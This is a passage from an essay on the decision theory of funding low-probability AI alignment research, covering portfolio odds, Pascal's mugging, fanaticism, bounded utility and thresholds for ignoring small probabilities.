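An investor with one venture deal will probably lose money, but one with many deals has a good chance of at least one big success. The same is true of research programs if they succeed or fail independently. With 30 programs at 5% each, the chance of at least one success is

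1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79, or 79%.

At 1% each, it is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26, or 26%.

A funder with 30 programs can expect at least one to work if the true odds are 5%, but all 30 will probably fail if they are 1%.

Alignment successes don't add up the way venture returns do. Thirty programs with a 5% chance of success each produce 1.5 successes on average. A second hit can double an investor's gains, but a second complete solution to alignment would add little to the first. The thirtieth program raises the chance of at least one success by only 1.1 percentage points, because there is a 77% chance that at least one of the other 29 succeeds. The estimate for the worked grant accounts for this by including a 40% chance that nobody else would have had the method in time.

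Venture deals aren't independent either, since a crash in one sector can make many companies fail together. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a portfolio of 40 deals, each with a 4% chance of becoming a "unicorn", the paper's term for an exceptionally successful company. The chance of no unicorns was 19.6% if the deals were independent and 32.4% if companies in the same sector tended to rise and fall together. The average number of unicorns was 1.6 in both cases.

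Spreading the deals over five sectors lowered the chance of no unicorns to 29.2%. It rose to 32.5% when the model also linked companies by region and type of founder. Sakamoto and colleagues assumed the overall strength of these links, using a typical value from research on bank loans, so the results illustrate the effect but don't measure its size.

Alignment programs could have much stronger links. Suppose all 30 rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has a 10% chance, so each still has a 5% chance overall. The chance of at least one success is now

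0.5 × (1 − 0.90³⁰) = 0.48, or 48%.

A shared deadline has the same effect. The table uses a 50% chance that the deadline is late enough for any program to finish, whether or not the assumption is true.

| What all 30 programs depend on | Chance of at least one success, at 5% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 79% | 26% |
| An assumption with a 50% chance of being true | 48% | 23% |
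| That assumption and a late enough deadline | 25% | 18% |
| An assumption with a 10% chance of being true | 10% | 10% |

When programs all depend on the same assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the chance that the assumption is true, however many a funder adds. A different kind of program can therefore help more than another of the same kind. If a funder already has the 30 programs, with their combined 48% chance of a success, another like them adds about 0.2 percentage points. A program that doesn't need the assumption adds about 0.5 points, even if its own chance of success is only 1%.

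The actual long shots in alignment share requirements, so their chances of success are not independent. ARC's research, ambitious interpretability and Wentworth's revised plan all require researchers to understand what is happening inside a neural network, and all have to finish before AI becomes too powerful. There are also far fewer than 30 such programs. Even if they were independent, five programs with a 5% chance each would have only a 23% chance of at least one success.

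### How alignment funding differs

According to BioSpace, 7,057 companies have active drug programs, so the drug industry can still produce new medicines every year even if nearly all of its programs fail. A large philanthropic funder like Coefficient Giving also supports many projects and can reasonably expect some of its grants to succeed. But a breakthrough in protein design doesn't lower the risk of AI takeover, so a funder that wants at least one success against that risk has to count only the programs that address it.

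Success is also easier to recognise in the three industries, even if it takes a long time. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the average time from the idea for a drug to its launch at 14 years. Peter Walker points out in *What Top 10 Percent VC Fund Performance Actually Looks Like* that venture funds started in 2017 still had unsettled returns about eight years later. The top tenth had at one point reached more than five times the money invested, but had since fallen back towards three. Eventually, though, the regulator approves the drug or the investor gets paid. If alignment research prevents an AI takeover, people may never know whether there would have been one. ARC can test whether it explains small networks, but success at that would be only an early step, like a drug passing Phase I.

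Investors can lose only what they put in, while alignment research can backfire and hurt other people. Drug companies and miners can also hurt others, but they face outside checks before operating on a large scale. A drug has to go through trials before doctors can prescribe it, and a mine needs an environmental assessment before anyone digs. Nobody has to approve an alignment method before researchers publish it.

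The payoffs in these industries are large but limited, so some odds are too low to justify a bet. A one-in-a-million chance at sales as large as Humira's would be worth at most $200,000. A venture fund whose hits return 64 times the investment and whose other deals return nothing needs about 1 hit in 64 deals to break even. An alignment funder who counts only people alive today also has a limit, but would break even on $1 million with a chance of about 1 in 41 million. If the funder also counts an unlimited number of future people, there may be no limit.

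A venture investor who keeps mistaking 0.05% chances for 5% chances loses money and will eventually struggle to raise more. The same mistake is harder to detect in alignment funding, because a funder who makes it sees a series of failures and some interesting papers, roughly as a good funder would.

The three industries show that accepting a 5% chance of success isn't irrational in itself. Drug companies accept those odds for cancer treatments, and venture investors accept them when seeking returns of ten times or more. That answers anyone who objects to alignment research only because it will probably fail, but it gives no reason to believe a particular estimate of 5%. Biomedtracker got its 6.7% by counting thousands of programs, while Christiano got his 10% by judging one that nobody has finished. If ARC's chance were actually 0.1%, the closest precedent would be a mining prospect, and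 mining companies accept those odds only for cheap initial exploration.

### Counting the hits in philanthropy

Peter Hurford set out to test whether hits-based giving works as well for charity as its supporters hope, but he abandoned the study for lack of public grant records. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* he worried that without good selection the approach would amount to "random giving". Even in a field with a few spectacular successes, the average project might do less good than the best global health charities.

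His plan was to list the twenty largest funders of foreign aid from 1975 to 2000, including government agencies, and pick the five largest that took a hits-based approach and the five largest that relied more on proven methods. For each funder, a researcher would take two of the largest grants that looked most likely to have had a high impact and two that looked average, 40 in all. Hurford and a colleague would then rank the grants without knowing who had funded them. They expected the main part to take 70 hours and raised the prize for completing it to $2,000. Nobody appears to have completed a comparable study since.

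*High-risk high-reward philanthropy* describes a 2018 analysis in which the research group Rethink Priorities compared the cost-effectiveness of research on seven vaccines with that of buying malaria nets. Research on the smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines was more cost-effective than nets, but only by a factor of about two if 60% of people were vaccinated. Smallpox was up to 30 times more cost-effective than nets if the estimate counted full eradication. The other four looked considerably worse than nets, and the worst, a vaccine for widespread Ebola, was 40 times less cost-effective.

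Seven vaccines are only part of a funder's record, so we can't tell from them how often such a funder succeeds. They do show how much the size of a success matters. If a success does twice as much good as the safe grant and a failure does none, half the grants have to succeed to match the safe option. If a success does 30 times as much good, 1 in 30 is enough.

Hurford's candidate for a hit at Open Philanthropy was its support for campaigns urging companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. This support made up 12.5% of its grants outside GiveWell's top charities at the time, and he thought it might do more good than malaria nets if the companies kept their promises. He expected that a full comparison of Open Philanthropy's grants would take years or decades, and that the value of its work on existential risk might never be known.

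## Whether accepting a long shot commits a funder to ever longer ones

A funder who accepts a 10% chance of success because the stakes are high may struggle to explain why 9.9% would be too low if the stakes were higher. The same problem arises at 9.8%, and so on down to the odds that Pascal accepts in Bostrom's story. A critic can therefore agree that 10% is an ordinary probability and still object that the funder's reasoning leads to Pascal's mugging.

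### One small step at a time

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, which offers 100 years and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

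A funder could face similar offers. Suppose the first grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and each new offer cuts the probability by 1% of its current value but would prevent more deaths if it succeeded. After n steps the chance is 0.10 × 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 1 in 10 billion after about 2,060 steps. Expected value never falls as long as the number of deaths prevented rises by slightly more than 1% at each step. If the number doubled each time, even a cautious funder would find each offer hard to refuse.

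Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: no chance is too small if the payoff is large enough.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

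Without timidity, a large enough increase in the payoff more than makes up for a small drop in probability. A finite number of such trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is therefore better than the sure good at the start.

Intransitive preferences expose a person to a money pump, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes as a combination of choices that leads to a sure loss. Suppose a funder prefers each grant in the series to the one before, but prefers the first grant to the last. The funder would pay a dollar for each of the 2,060 swaps and one more dollar to return to the start, ending up with the original grant and $2,061 less. If all the grants were available at once, the funder couldn't settle on one, because another would always look better.

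### The cost of refusing a step

A timid funder has to turn down at least one of the steps. Beckstead and Thomas show how odd it would be to turn down the step from 10% to 9.9%. In their example, a raffle gives a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each version seems clearly better than the last because, if started, it almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen to 9.9%. A funder who prefers the original machine to this one must reject at least one of the improvements or give up transitivity.

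Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose one project has a probability p of creating N good lives, and a rival has a far smaller probability q of creating a far smaller number, n. The first project is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy contains n good lives exactly when the first project would succeed. If we count those lives, choosing the first project gives a probability p of n + N good lives, while choosing the rival gives a slightly higher probability, p + q, of n good lives. For some values of these numbers, a timid person must deny that the first project is better, although neither project affects the galaxy.

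### Bounded utility

The most natural explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit. In expected utility theory, people multiply probabilities by utilities, which are numbers representing how much each outcome should count in a decision. Utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to the good done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that even a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare can use any utility function that increases with total welfare, including one that levels off.

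Suppose a funder uses the formula

utility = L / (L + 1 billion),

where L is the number of lives saved. Saving a billion lives has a utility of 0.5, and no number of lives has a utility as high as 1. The table shows how many lives a gamble would have to save to match a 10% chance of saving 5,000.

| Chance of success | Lives needed without a limit | Lives needed with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | about 50,000 |
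| 1 in 1 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1.5 million | 750 million | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1.9 million | 950 million | 19 billion |
| 1 in 2.1 million | 1.05 billion | no number is enough |

The limit hardly affects ordinary gambles but stops the series at about 1 in 2 million. But where the series stops depends entirely on the billion in the formula. If the funder had chosen a trillion, the series would have continued to about 1 in 2 billion. Kosonen notes that a mugger can still succeed against someone whose utility has a limit, if the limit is high enough.

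Kosonen also notes, as a reason to accept a limit, that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply one. But limits have strange consequences when payoffs are large. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is very close to the limit, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years, making the first coin toss better.

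A limit can also conflict with the interests of everyone affected. Suppose a billion people can either each have one extra happy year for certain, or toss a single coin that gives them all 2.1 extra years on heads and none on tails. The coin toss gives each person 1.05 extra years on average. But with the same formula applied to years, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the coin toss only 0.34, so the funder would choose the certain option even though it is worse for everybody. Kosonen shows that this kind of conflict arises whenever someone combines bounded utility with the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of people's wellbeing.

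A limit on utility doesn't rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude the possibility that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world's total value is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Someone with bounded utility might therefore choose to help a few people if the past was horrible rather than everyone if it was good.

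Work on existential risk can benefit from the same effect. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that such work usually makes a small change to a middling probability, as a vote does in a close election, and rarely offers a tiny chance of survival in an otherwise doomed world. The worked grant raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 80% to 80.004%. Suppose the funder applies the formula to the number of people alive, and a takeover would kill all 8.2 billion. Preventing the takeover then raises utility by 0.89, most of the available range, while saving 200 people from malaria when 8.2 billion are already alive raises it by only about 2 billionths. The grant does about 15,000 times as much good as malaria nets, compared with 1,640 times when utility is unbounded. A funder who adopts bounded utility to avoid being mugged could therefore end up more committed to the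 worked grant than before.

### The cost of never refusing

A reckless funder, who accepts every step, avoids these problems but faces others. The best known comes from the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. The game is therefore worth more than any prize it can give, and a player should want to trade any winnings for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people face games like this even if they reject expected value, as long as they accept that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

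Recklessness also gives infinite payoffs complete priority. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently large finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything looking for it instead of building a utopia, for as long as any doubt remained.

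In Kosonen's version of the mugging, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss in which heads brings humanity a vast paradise and tails brings everyone fifty years of torture. Satan will repeat the offer up to 20 million times. The coin is so biased that the chance of ever getting heads is negligible, but Satan makes the paradise large enough to compensate, and Pascal accepts what will almost certainly be a billion years of torture for everyone. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that people's intuitions about such numbers may be unreliable. That is a reasonable caution about the size of the paradise, but people don't need good intuitions about large numbers to see that a billion years of torture for everyone would be terrible.

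### Wilkinson's defense and Russell's doubts

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that denying it is even stranger. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, analyses Wilkinson's main argument, which concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Historians know little about how many people lived well there. Wilkinson imagines someone who rejects fanaticism and thinks that a particular long shot is no better than a sure good.

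If the uncertainty about the past is spread out in the right way, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure good to bring the total good in history up to any given level, and more likely for some levels. The long shot then "stochastically dominates" the sure good. Almost everyone accepts that an option that stochastically dominates another is better, so the person should now prefer the long shot.

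But suppose archaeologists then find out exactly what happened in the Indus Valley. Whatever they find is a fixed fact about the distant past and shouldn't affect the choice, so the person goes back to thinking the long shot is no better. The person can predict this change of mind before anyone starts digging. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd to prefer the long shot now while knowing that any discovery would remove the preference, more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

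Russell agrees that this is strange, but shows that fanatics have the same problem. Of two independent St Petersburg games, the one with slightly larger prizes is better. But once a fanatic learns what that game paid, which is always a finite amount, the other game looks at least as good. So the fanatic also has a preference that would disappear whatever they learned. Wilkinson's argument relies on a principle that forbids such preferences, and Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

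Russell finds a similar flaw in Beckstead and Thomas's argument about the distant galaxy. The argument relies on the principle that if one option is better than another, adding the same distant events to both can't change this. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and let X and Y be games with the same odds that create one life fewer in each case. W is better than X and better than Y, so by this principle, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than playing X here and Y there. Russell then links the games with an extra coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. On tails, X and Y swap results. X and Y each keep the right odds, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W that share one result also create exactly that many, so they can't be better than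 X and Y together if only the number of lives matters.

Both arguments for fanaticism can be repaired by applying their principles only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Any real grant could fit that description, but Russell worries that the reasons for believing the principles in finite cases support them just as much in infinite ones, where they fail. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and thinks it's premature to be confident either way. That seems right, so a funder who accepts a 10% chance isn't necessarily committed to ever longer shots just because nobody can say which step to refuse.

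### Tarsney's alternative

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) proposes that rationality requires only stochastic dominance when people choose between gambles. This requirement looks far too weak when gambles are considered in isolation. For example, a 10% chance of 20 units doesn't stochastically dominate a sure 1 unit, because it leaves a 90% chance of nothing. But someone who cares about the total good in the world is also very uncertain about how much good there already is, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty can make the gamble dominant.

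Suppose the good in the rest of the world is most likely to be near some central figure, and the likelihood halves with every 1,000 units away from it. Adding a sure unit then reduces the chance of ending up below any given low total by 0.069% of what it was. A gamble dominates the sure unit if it reduces that chance by at least as much, since low totals are where a gamble has the most difficulty matching the sure unit. All the gambles in the table have an expected value of 2 units, twice the sure gain.

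| Option | Reduction in the chance of a low total | Does it dominate the sure unit? |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 unit | 0.069% | |
| 10% chance of 20 units | 0.138% | Yes |
| 1% chance of 200 units | 0.129% | Yes |
| 0.1% chance of 2,000 units | 0.075% | Yes |
| 0.01% chance of 20,000 units | 0.010% | No |

A gamble with a 0.01% chance of success can't reduce the chance of a low total by more than 0.01 percentage points, however large the prize, because it adds nothing the other 99.99% of the time. In this example, nobody has to accept a gamble with less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of success, but they have to accept a likelier one if the prize is large enough. Real background uncertainty is much greater than in the example, so Tarsney's own conservative estimate of the threshold is lower, at around one in a billion.

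Below the threshold, the sure unit doesn't dominate the gamble either, so a person may choose whichever they like. Russell calls this a "half-hearted" rejection of fanaticism. Tarsney considers it an advantage, because he thinks most people see extreme gambles as optional, not irrational. In his 2023 paper, he argues that a rule requiring people to refuse them would conflict with very plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences shouldn't be circular.

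*Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* notes that people sometimes use the appeal of a guaranteed payoff to justify avoiding speculative research. Tarsney's rule gives that argument little support for the worked grant. With background uncertainty of the same shape, the grant dominates saving 200 lives with malaria nets if the likelihood halves no faster than once every 3.5 million lives. Anyone who counts all the good in the world is surely at least that uncertain about the total.

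By the same calculation, however, Bostrom's Pascal would have to hand over his wallet if the likelihood halved every 7 quadrillion happy days or more. That is about 58 times all the days that people alive now can expect to live, but someone who thinks other galaxies may be inhabited could easily be that uncertain. If the uncertainty instead followed a bell curve, very low totals would be so rare that the sure unit would always do better at those totals, and no gamble like those in the table would dominate it. Tarsney's threshold therefore depends on beliefs about distant places that have nothing to do with the mugger or the grant.

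### What actual programs offer

A funder doesn't have to solve the paradox before making a grant, because each step in the argument requires a larger payoff that someone can deliver. A funder who accepts a 5% chance of preventing an AI takeover has taken only the first step. A rival alignment program with a 0.05% chance would prevent the same takeover, not one a hundred times as bad. If it costs the same, it is a worse bet, and the funder can turn it down without being timid.

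If only people alive today count, the payoffs also have an upper limit. To prevent as many deaths in expectation as a 10% chance of saving 5,000 people, a grant with a 1 in 16 million chance of success would have to save all 8.2 billion people alive. The series reaches that point after about 1,420 steps, which is further than many people would like to go, but it can't continue past it. The size of the world's population sets this limit, so the funder doesn't have to choose one. A rule of ignoring all sufficiently small probabilities would also stop the series, but the funder would have to choose the cut-off.

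This reply fails when the funder uses future people to enlarge the stakes, because the stakes can then grow at later steps through a larger estimate of how many people will live, without a more effective program. If the funder gives even a 1% chance to Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives, the series can continue for more than 10,000 steps, to a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Almost anything that might affect human survival would then look better than malaria nets.

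Being fairly sure that future people don't count may not be enough to prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas consider people who are unsure which theory of value is correct and handle that uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, as some philosophers recommend. Under plausible assumptions, such a person's utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the theories they take seriously. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however little weight that theory gets. The person then has to be reckless. They could avoid this by acting only on the theory that seems most likely.

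A reckless funder might still support alignment research. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that if infinite value is possible, a flourishing future civilisation would probably have the best chance of achieving it, so helping humanity survive could be the best choice either way. But the funder's main reason for preventing a takeover would then be the remote possibility that someone eventually finds a source of infinite value, and the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a minor consideration.

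## Ignoring small probabilities, for one grant and for a portfolio

A funder can avoid accepting ever longer shots by setting a discounting threshold, a probability below which it treats an outcome as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century as a solution to the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value only if the player counts every prize, however unlikely. He also saw that it is difficult to decide where to set the threshold.

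### Where people have put the threshold

The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. According to Kosonen, this was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a chance that reasonable people ignore. That daily risk corresponds to a yearly risk of about 3.6%. An American man of that age now has a yearly risk of less than 1%, so the same reasoning today would put the threshold below 1 in 36,500.

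The mathematician Condorcet proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought nobody would worry about it. His comparison suits the worked grant better than Buffon's because the grant also makes a small change to an existing risk.

In *Les probabilités et la vie* (1943), the mathematician Émile Borel set different thresholds for ignoring small probabilities at different scales. For one person he chose one in a million, roughly a Parisian's daily risk of dying in a traffic accident. Anyone who stayed indoors to avoid that risk would seem mad. For humanity he divided that by a billion, roughly the human population, to get one in a quadrillion.

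The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends thresholds today, derived his own from what he would pay for a gamble. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* reports that he would pay $50 for a St Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on, if every extra dollar were worth as much to him as the last. Each prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the game is worth $50 to someone who counts the first 50 prizes and ignores the rest. The 50th prize has a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, and the 51st has half that chance. Monton's threshold is between the two, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. It would let Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet, because he put the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, but it wouldn't have helped him if he had said 1 in 1 quadrillion.

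The table applies each threshold to the chance of making the difference. The last column assumes linear returns.

| Threshold | Worked grant (1 in 25,000) | Whole program (1 in 250) | Smallest gift to the program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Passes | $2.5 million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Passes | Passes | about $173,000 |
| Borel, for one person, 1 in 1 million | Passes | Passes | $25,000 |
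| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Passes | Passes | about a thousandth of a cent |

The everyday risks used to justify the first three thresholds support them only weakly. People may ignore the chance of dying today because they can do little about it before tomorrow, and many would still pay for something that reduced it. Ignoring Buffon's daily risk for a year also means ignoring a 3.6% chance of death over that year.

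Monton has a more general reason for ignoring small probabilities. People live only once, so a policy that would work out well on average over millions of lives can easily make their one life go badly. This applies less to a large funder, which makes many grants and can survive the failure of most of them. But even a thousand independent grants like the one in the worked example would together have a 96% chance of making no difference, so the funder can't rely on getting the average result either.

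### Two rules and what they ignore

The simplest rule removes every outcome with a probability below the threshold, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. Kosonen considers a tail version more plausible. It orders the outcomes from worst to best, cuts an amount of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and rescales the rest in the same way. The table applies both rules to an invented project, with a threshold of 1%.

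| Lives saved | Actual probability | Simple rule | Tail rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 200 | 47.6% | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 12,000 | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected lives saved** | **272** | **98** | **159** |

The simple rule ignores the chance of saving 100 lives, even though that outcome is not extreme. Its result also depends on how someone describes the possibilities. If the funder enters the two best outcomes as a single 1.6% chance of saving about 11,000 people, the project's value rises from 98 lives to 273 under the simple rule, but only from 159 to 165 under the tail rule. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a driver who considers the chance of an accident separately for each inch of the journey. Each chance is negligible, so the simple rule gives the driver no reason to wear a seat belt.

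Neither rule ignores the grant in the worked example, even at Buffon's threshold. Takeover has a probability of about 20% and no takeover about 80%, so both outcomes are far too likely to ignore. The tail rule trims 0.01 percentage points from each end whether or not the funder pays, so the grant still lowers takeover risk by 0.004 points. Kosonen argues more generally that the tail rule counts small reductions in extinction risk, even if extinction is unlikely, as long as better and worse futures both have a reasonable chance.

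But the tail rule would also count the offer in Thornley's story, where a stranger claims to be able to influence a coin toss that sends everyone to heaven or hell. Heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so neither is small enough to ignore. The stranger's 1 in a bajillion chance of changing the result therefore still counts, and if enough people are at stake, the listener should pay under the rule.

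To ignore tiny chances of making the difference, a rule has to compare what happens if the funder pays with what happens otherwise. For the worked grant there are three possibilities:

- AI takes over either way (19.996%).
- AI takes over unless the funder pays (0.004%).
- AI doesn't take over either way (80%).

With Buffon's threshold, the funder ignores the middle possibility, so the grant is no better than doing nothing. Kosonen calls this baseline state discounting. She applies it to a donor with $10,000, who could save about 2.5 lives through malaria nets or have a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe. With any threshold above 1 in 10 billion, the donor should choose the nets. This version matches the worry about Pascal's mugging, but its result depends on how many contributions the funder considers together.

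### The problem of units

Suppose 100 funders each have $1 million for ARC's program and all use Buffon's threshold. Each has a 1 in 25,000 chance of making the difference, so none of them funds it. A single funder with $100 million and the same threshold would fund all of it. The money available and the effect it could have on takeover risk are the same in both cases.

Lewis's pedestrian has a similar problem. The risk of crossing once without looking is below Buffon's threshold, so a pedestrian who follows the rule would never look, even though the combined risk of 13 crossings is above it.

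Rethink Priorities discusses an example from Richard Yetter Chappell in which an asteroid will kill everyone unless someone deflects it. Each of a billion people can fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it. If everyone fires, there is about a 63% chance that at least one missile hits. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. Kosonen, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls cases like this Each-We Dilemmas. In these cases, each person does better by the standard of the theory they follow, but together they do worse by it.

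Kosonen considers a remedy she calls collective difference-making, under which each person asks whether everyone together has a large enough chance of making the difference. One way to do this is to lower the threshold until such dilemmas disappear. Another is to judge everyone's choices as if a single person faced them in sequence. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith already recommend a similar approach to one person's choices over time, which would solve the pedestrian's problem.

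The mugger's offer still fails the collective test, because paying him many times is no more likely to work than paying him once. Each payment to ARC's program does add to the chance of success, at least if returns are linear, and together the payments bring it to 1 in 250.

However, the test makes a funder's decision depend strangely on other people. With linear returns, the worked grant lowers takeover risk by 0.004 points whether or not anyone else gives. Yet under the test, a funder with Buffon's threshold should fund it if others will supply the remaining $99 million, but not if no one else will contribute. It is also unclear whose choices count, and Kosonen asks about small children, animals, and intelligent aliens. If we leave some of them out, we may face the same dilemma with them.

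There are several proposals for choosing the group. One would include only people who intend to contribute to a shared project. Evidential decision theory, under which people should treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will do, would include anyone who reasons similarly. Lewis would accept a chance if it is large enough on any reasonable way of dividing up the action.

All of these can give awkward results. If we group only the gifts that succeed or fail together, the hundred funders can pay for ARC's program, but the billion people still don't fire their missiles, because each missile hits or misses independently. If we group everything that serves the same goal, the billion people do fire, but a hopeless alignment program could also pass by sharing a group with ARC's. To exclude it, we would have to ask how much it adds to the group's chance of success, which again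 raises the question of when an addition is too small to count.

The choice between those two groupings makes little difference for the worked grant, because both give a chance far above Buffon's threshold. ARC's program has a 1 in 250 chance on its own, and if ten programs with separate effects of that size lowered takeover risk by 4 points, alignment funding would have a chance of at least 1 in 25. The grant falls below the threshold only if the funder judges it alone, and anyone who insists on that also has to tell the billion people not to fire. Kosonen similarly concludes that thresholds don't defeat the case for reducing existential risk if people should consider the collective chance, and that the dilemmas make thresholds implausible if they shouldn't.

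### Arbitrary cut-offs and dominated choices

Monton accepts that the threshold is subjective, although he thinks 1 in 2 would be irrational and an astronomically small number would be unreasonable. A subjective threshold is easier to accept for someone gambling with their own money. Kosonen points out that the idea fits less well with ethics, where the question is which option is better, not only which one somebody prefers. A grantmaker who turns down a program because of a personal threshold owes other people a reason for that threshold, and being willing to pay $50 for a particular gamble is a weak reason.

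A cut-off also stops people from ranking the options below it by their chance of success. If two missile launchers are free, and one has a 50% chance of hitting the asteroid while the other has a 49% chance, anyone would take the first. If the chances are instead 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 2 billion, a person who treats both as zero has no reason to prefer either. The obvious fix is to use small probabilities as tie-breakers.

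That isn't enough to fix the simple rule, as one of Kosonen's examples shows. Option A has a 50% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying $100. Option B is the same, except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one case, which has a probability of 1%. B is never worse and sometimes better. But with a threshold of 3%, the simple rule ignores the $100 prizes and values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00, so it chooses A with no tie to break. The tail rule values both at about $5.10 and correctly breaks the tie in favor of B.

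### A sequence of choices that loses money

The tail rule has its own problem, which Kosonen shows with a money pump. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and someone has a 98% chance of getting $1 and a 2% chance of facing a coin toss. The toss pays $1 on heads and costs them $1 million on tails. Their overall chance of losing $1 million is 1%, which the tail rule cuts off, so they value the arrangement at $1.

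Suppose that whenever the coin toss comes up, someone will offer to cancel it for free. The person knows they will accept, because by then the chance of losing $1 million will be 50%. But at the start, the tail rule values the arrangement with the cancellation at only 99 cents. The person should therefore pay up to about a cent to prevent the offer, even though they could have kept the original arrangement for nothing by planning to decline it.

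The usual reply is that a rational person can make the best plan and stick to it. Here that would mean going ahead with a coin toss that either wins $1 or loses $1 million, even though the person could back out for free. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this, and the loss could be made as large as we like. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't apply only to thresholds, since, as she notes, people whose utility has no upper limit are vulnerable to other money pumps.

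### Cibinel's dilemma

In some gambles every outcome is unlikely, as in a lottery with a million different prizes, and it would be absurd to ignore all of them. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore needs a procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure, including the tail rule, leads either to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

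Kosonen gives examples of both problems. In one, the tail rule requires Pascal to pay the mugger if Pascal already has a reasonable chance of an equally good outcome some other way, such as by going to heaven. The mugger's prize is then no longer at the extreme end of what might happen to Pascal, so the rule doesn't exclude it.

Her example of a circle uses a random number from 1 to 100, a threshold of 2%, and a rule that compares options in pairs and ignores unlikely differences between them:

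- Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

A beats B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count. B beats C, because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is too small. But C beats A, because A does better only when the number is 2, which has a 1% probability, also too small to count, and C pays $1 more for every number from 3 to 100. A funder with these preferences couldn't settle on any of the three.

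Beckstead and Thomas proved that every solution to the paradox of tiny probabilities has some drawback, and a defender of thresholds can point to this. But thresholds are attractive mainly because they seem simple, and they look no simpler than bounded utility once a funder has to choose the threshold, the unit and the procedure, and accept that a sequence of its choices can be exploited.

### When the evidence is too coarse

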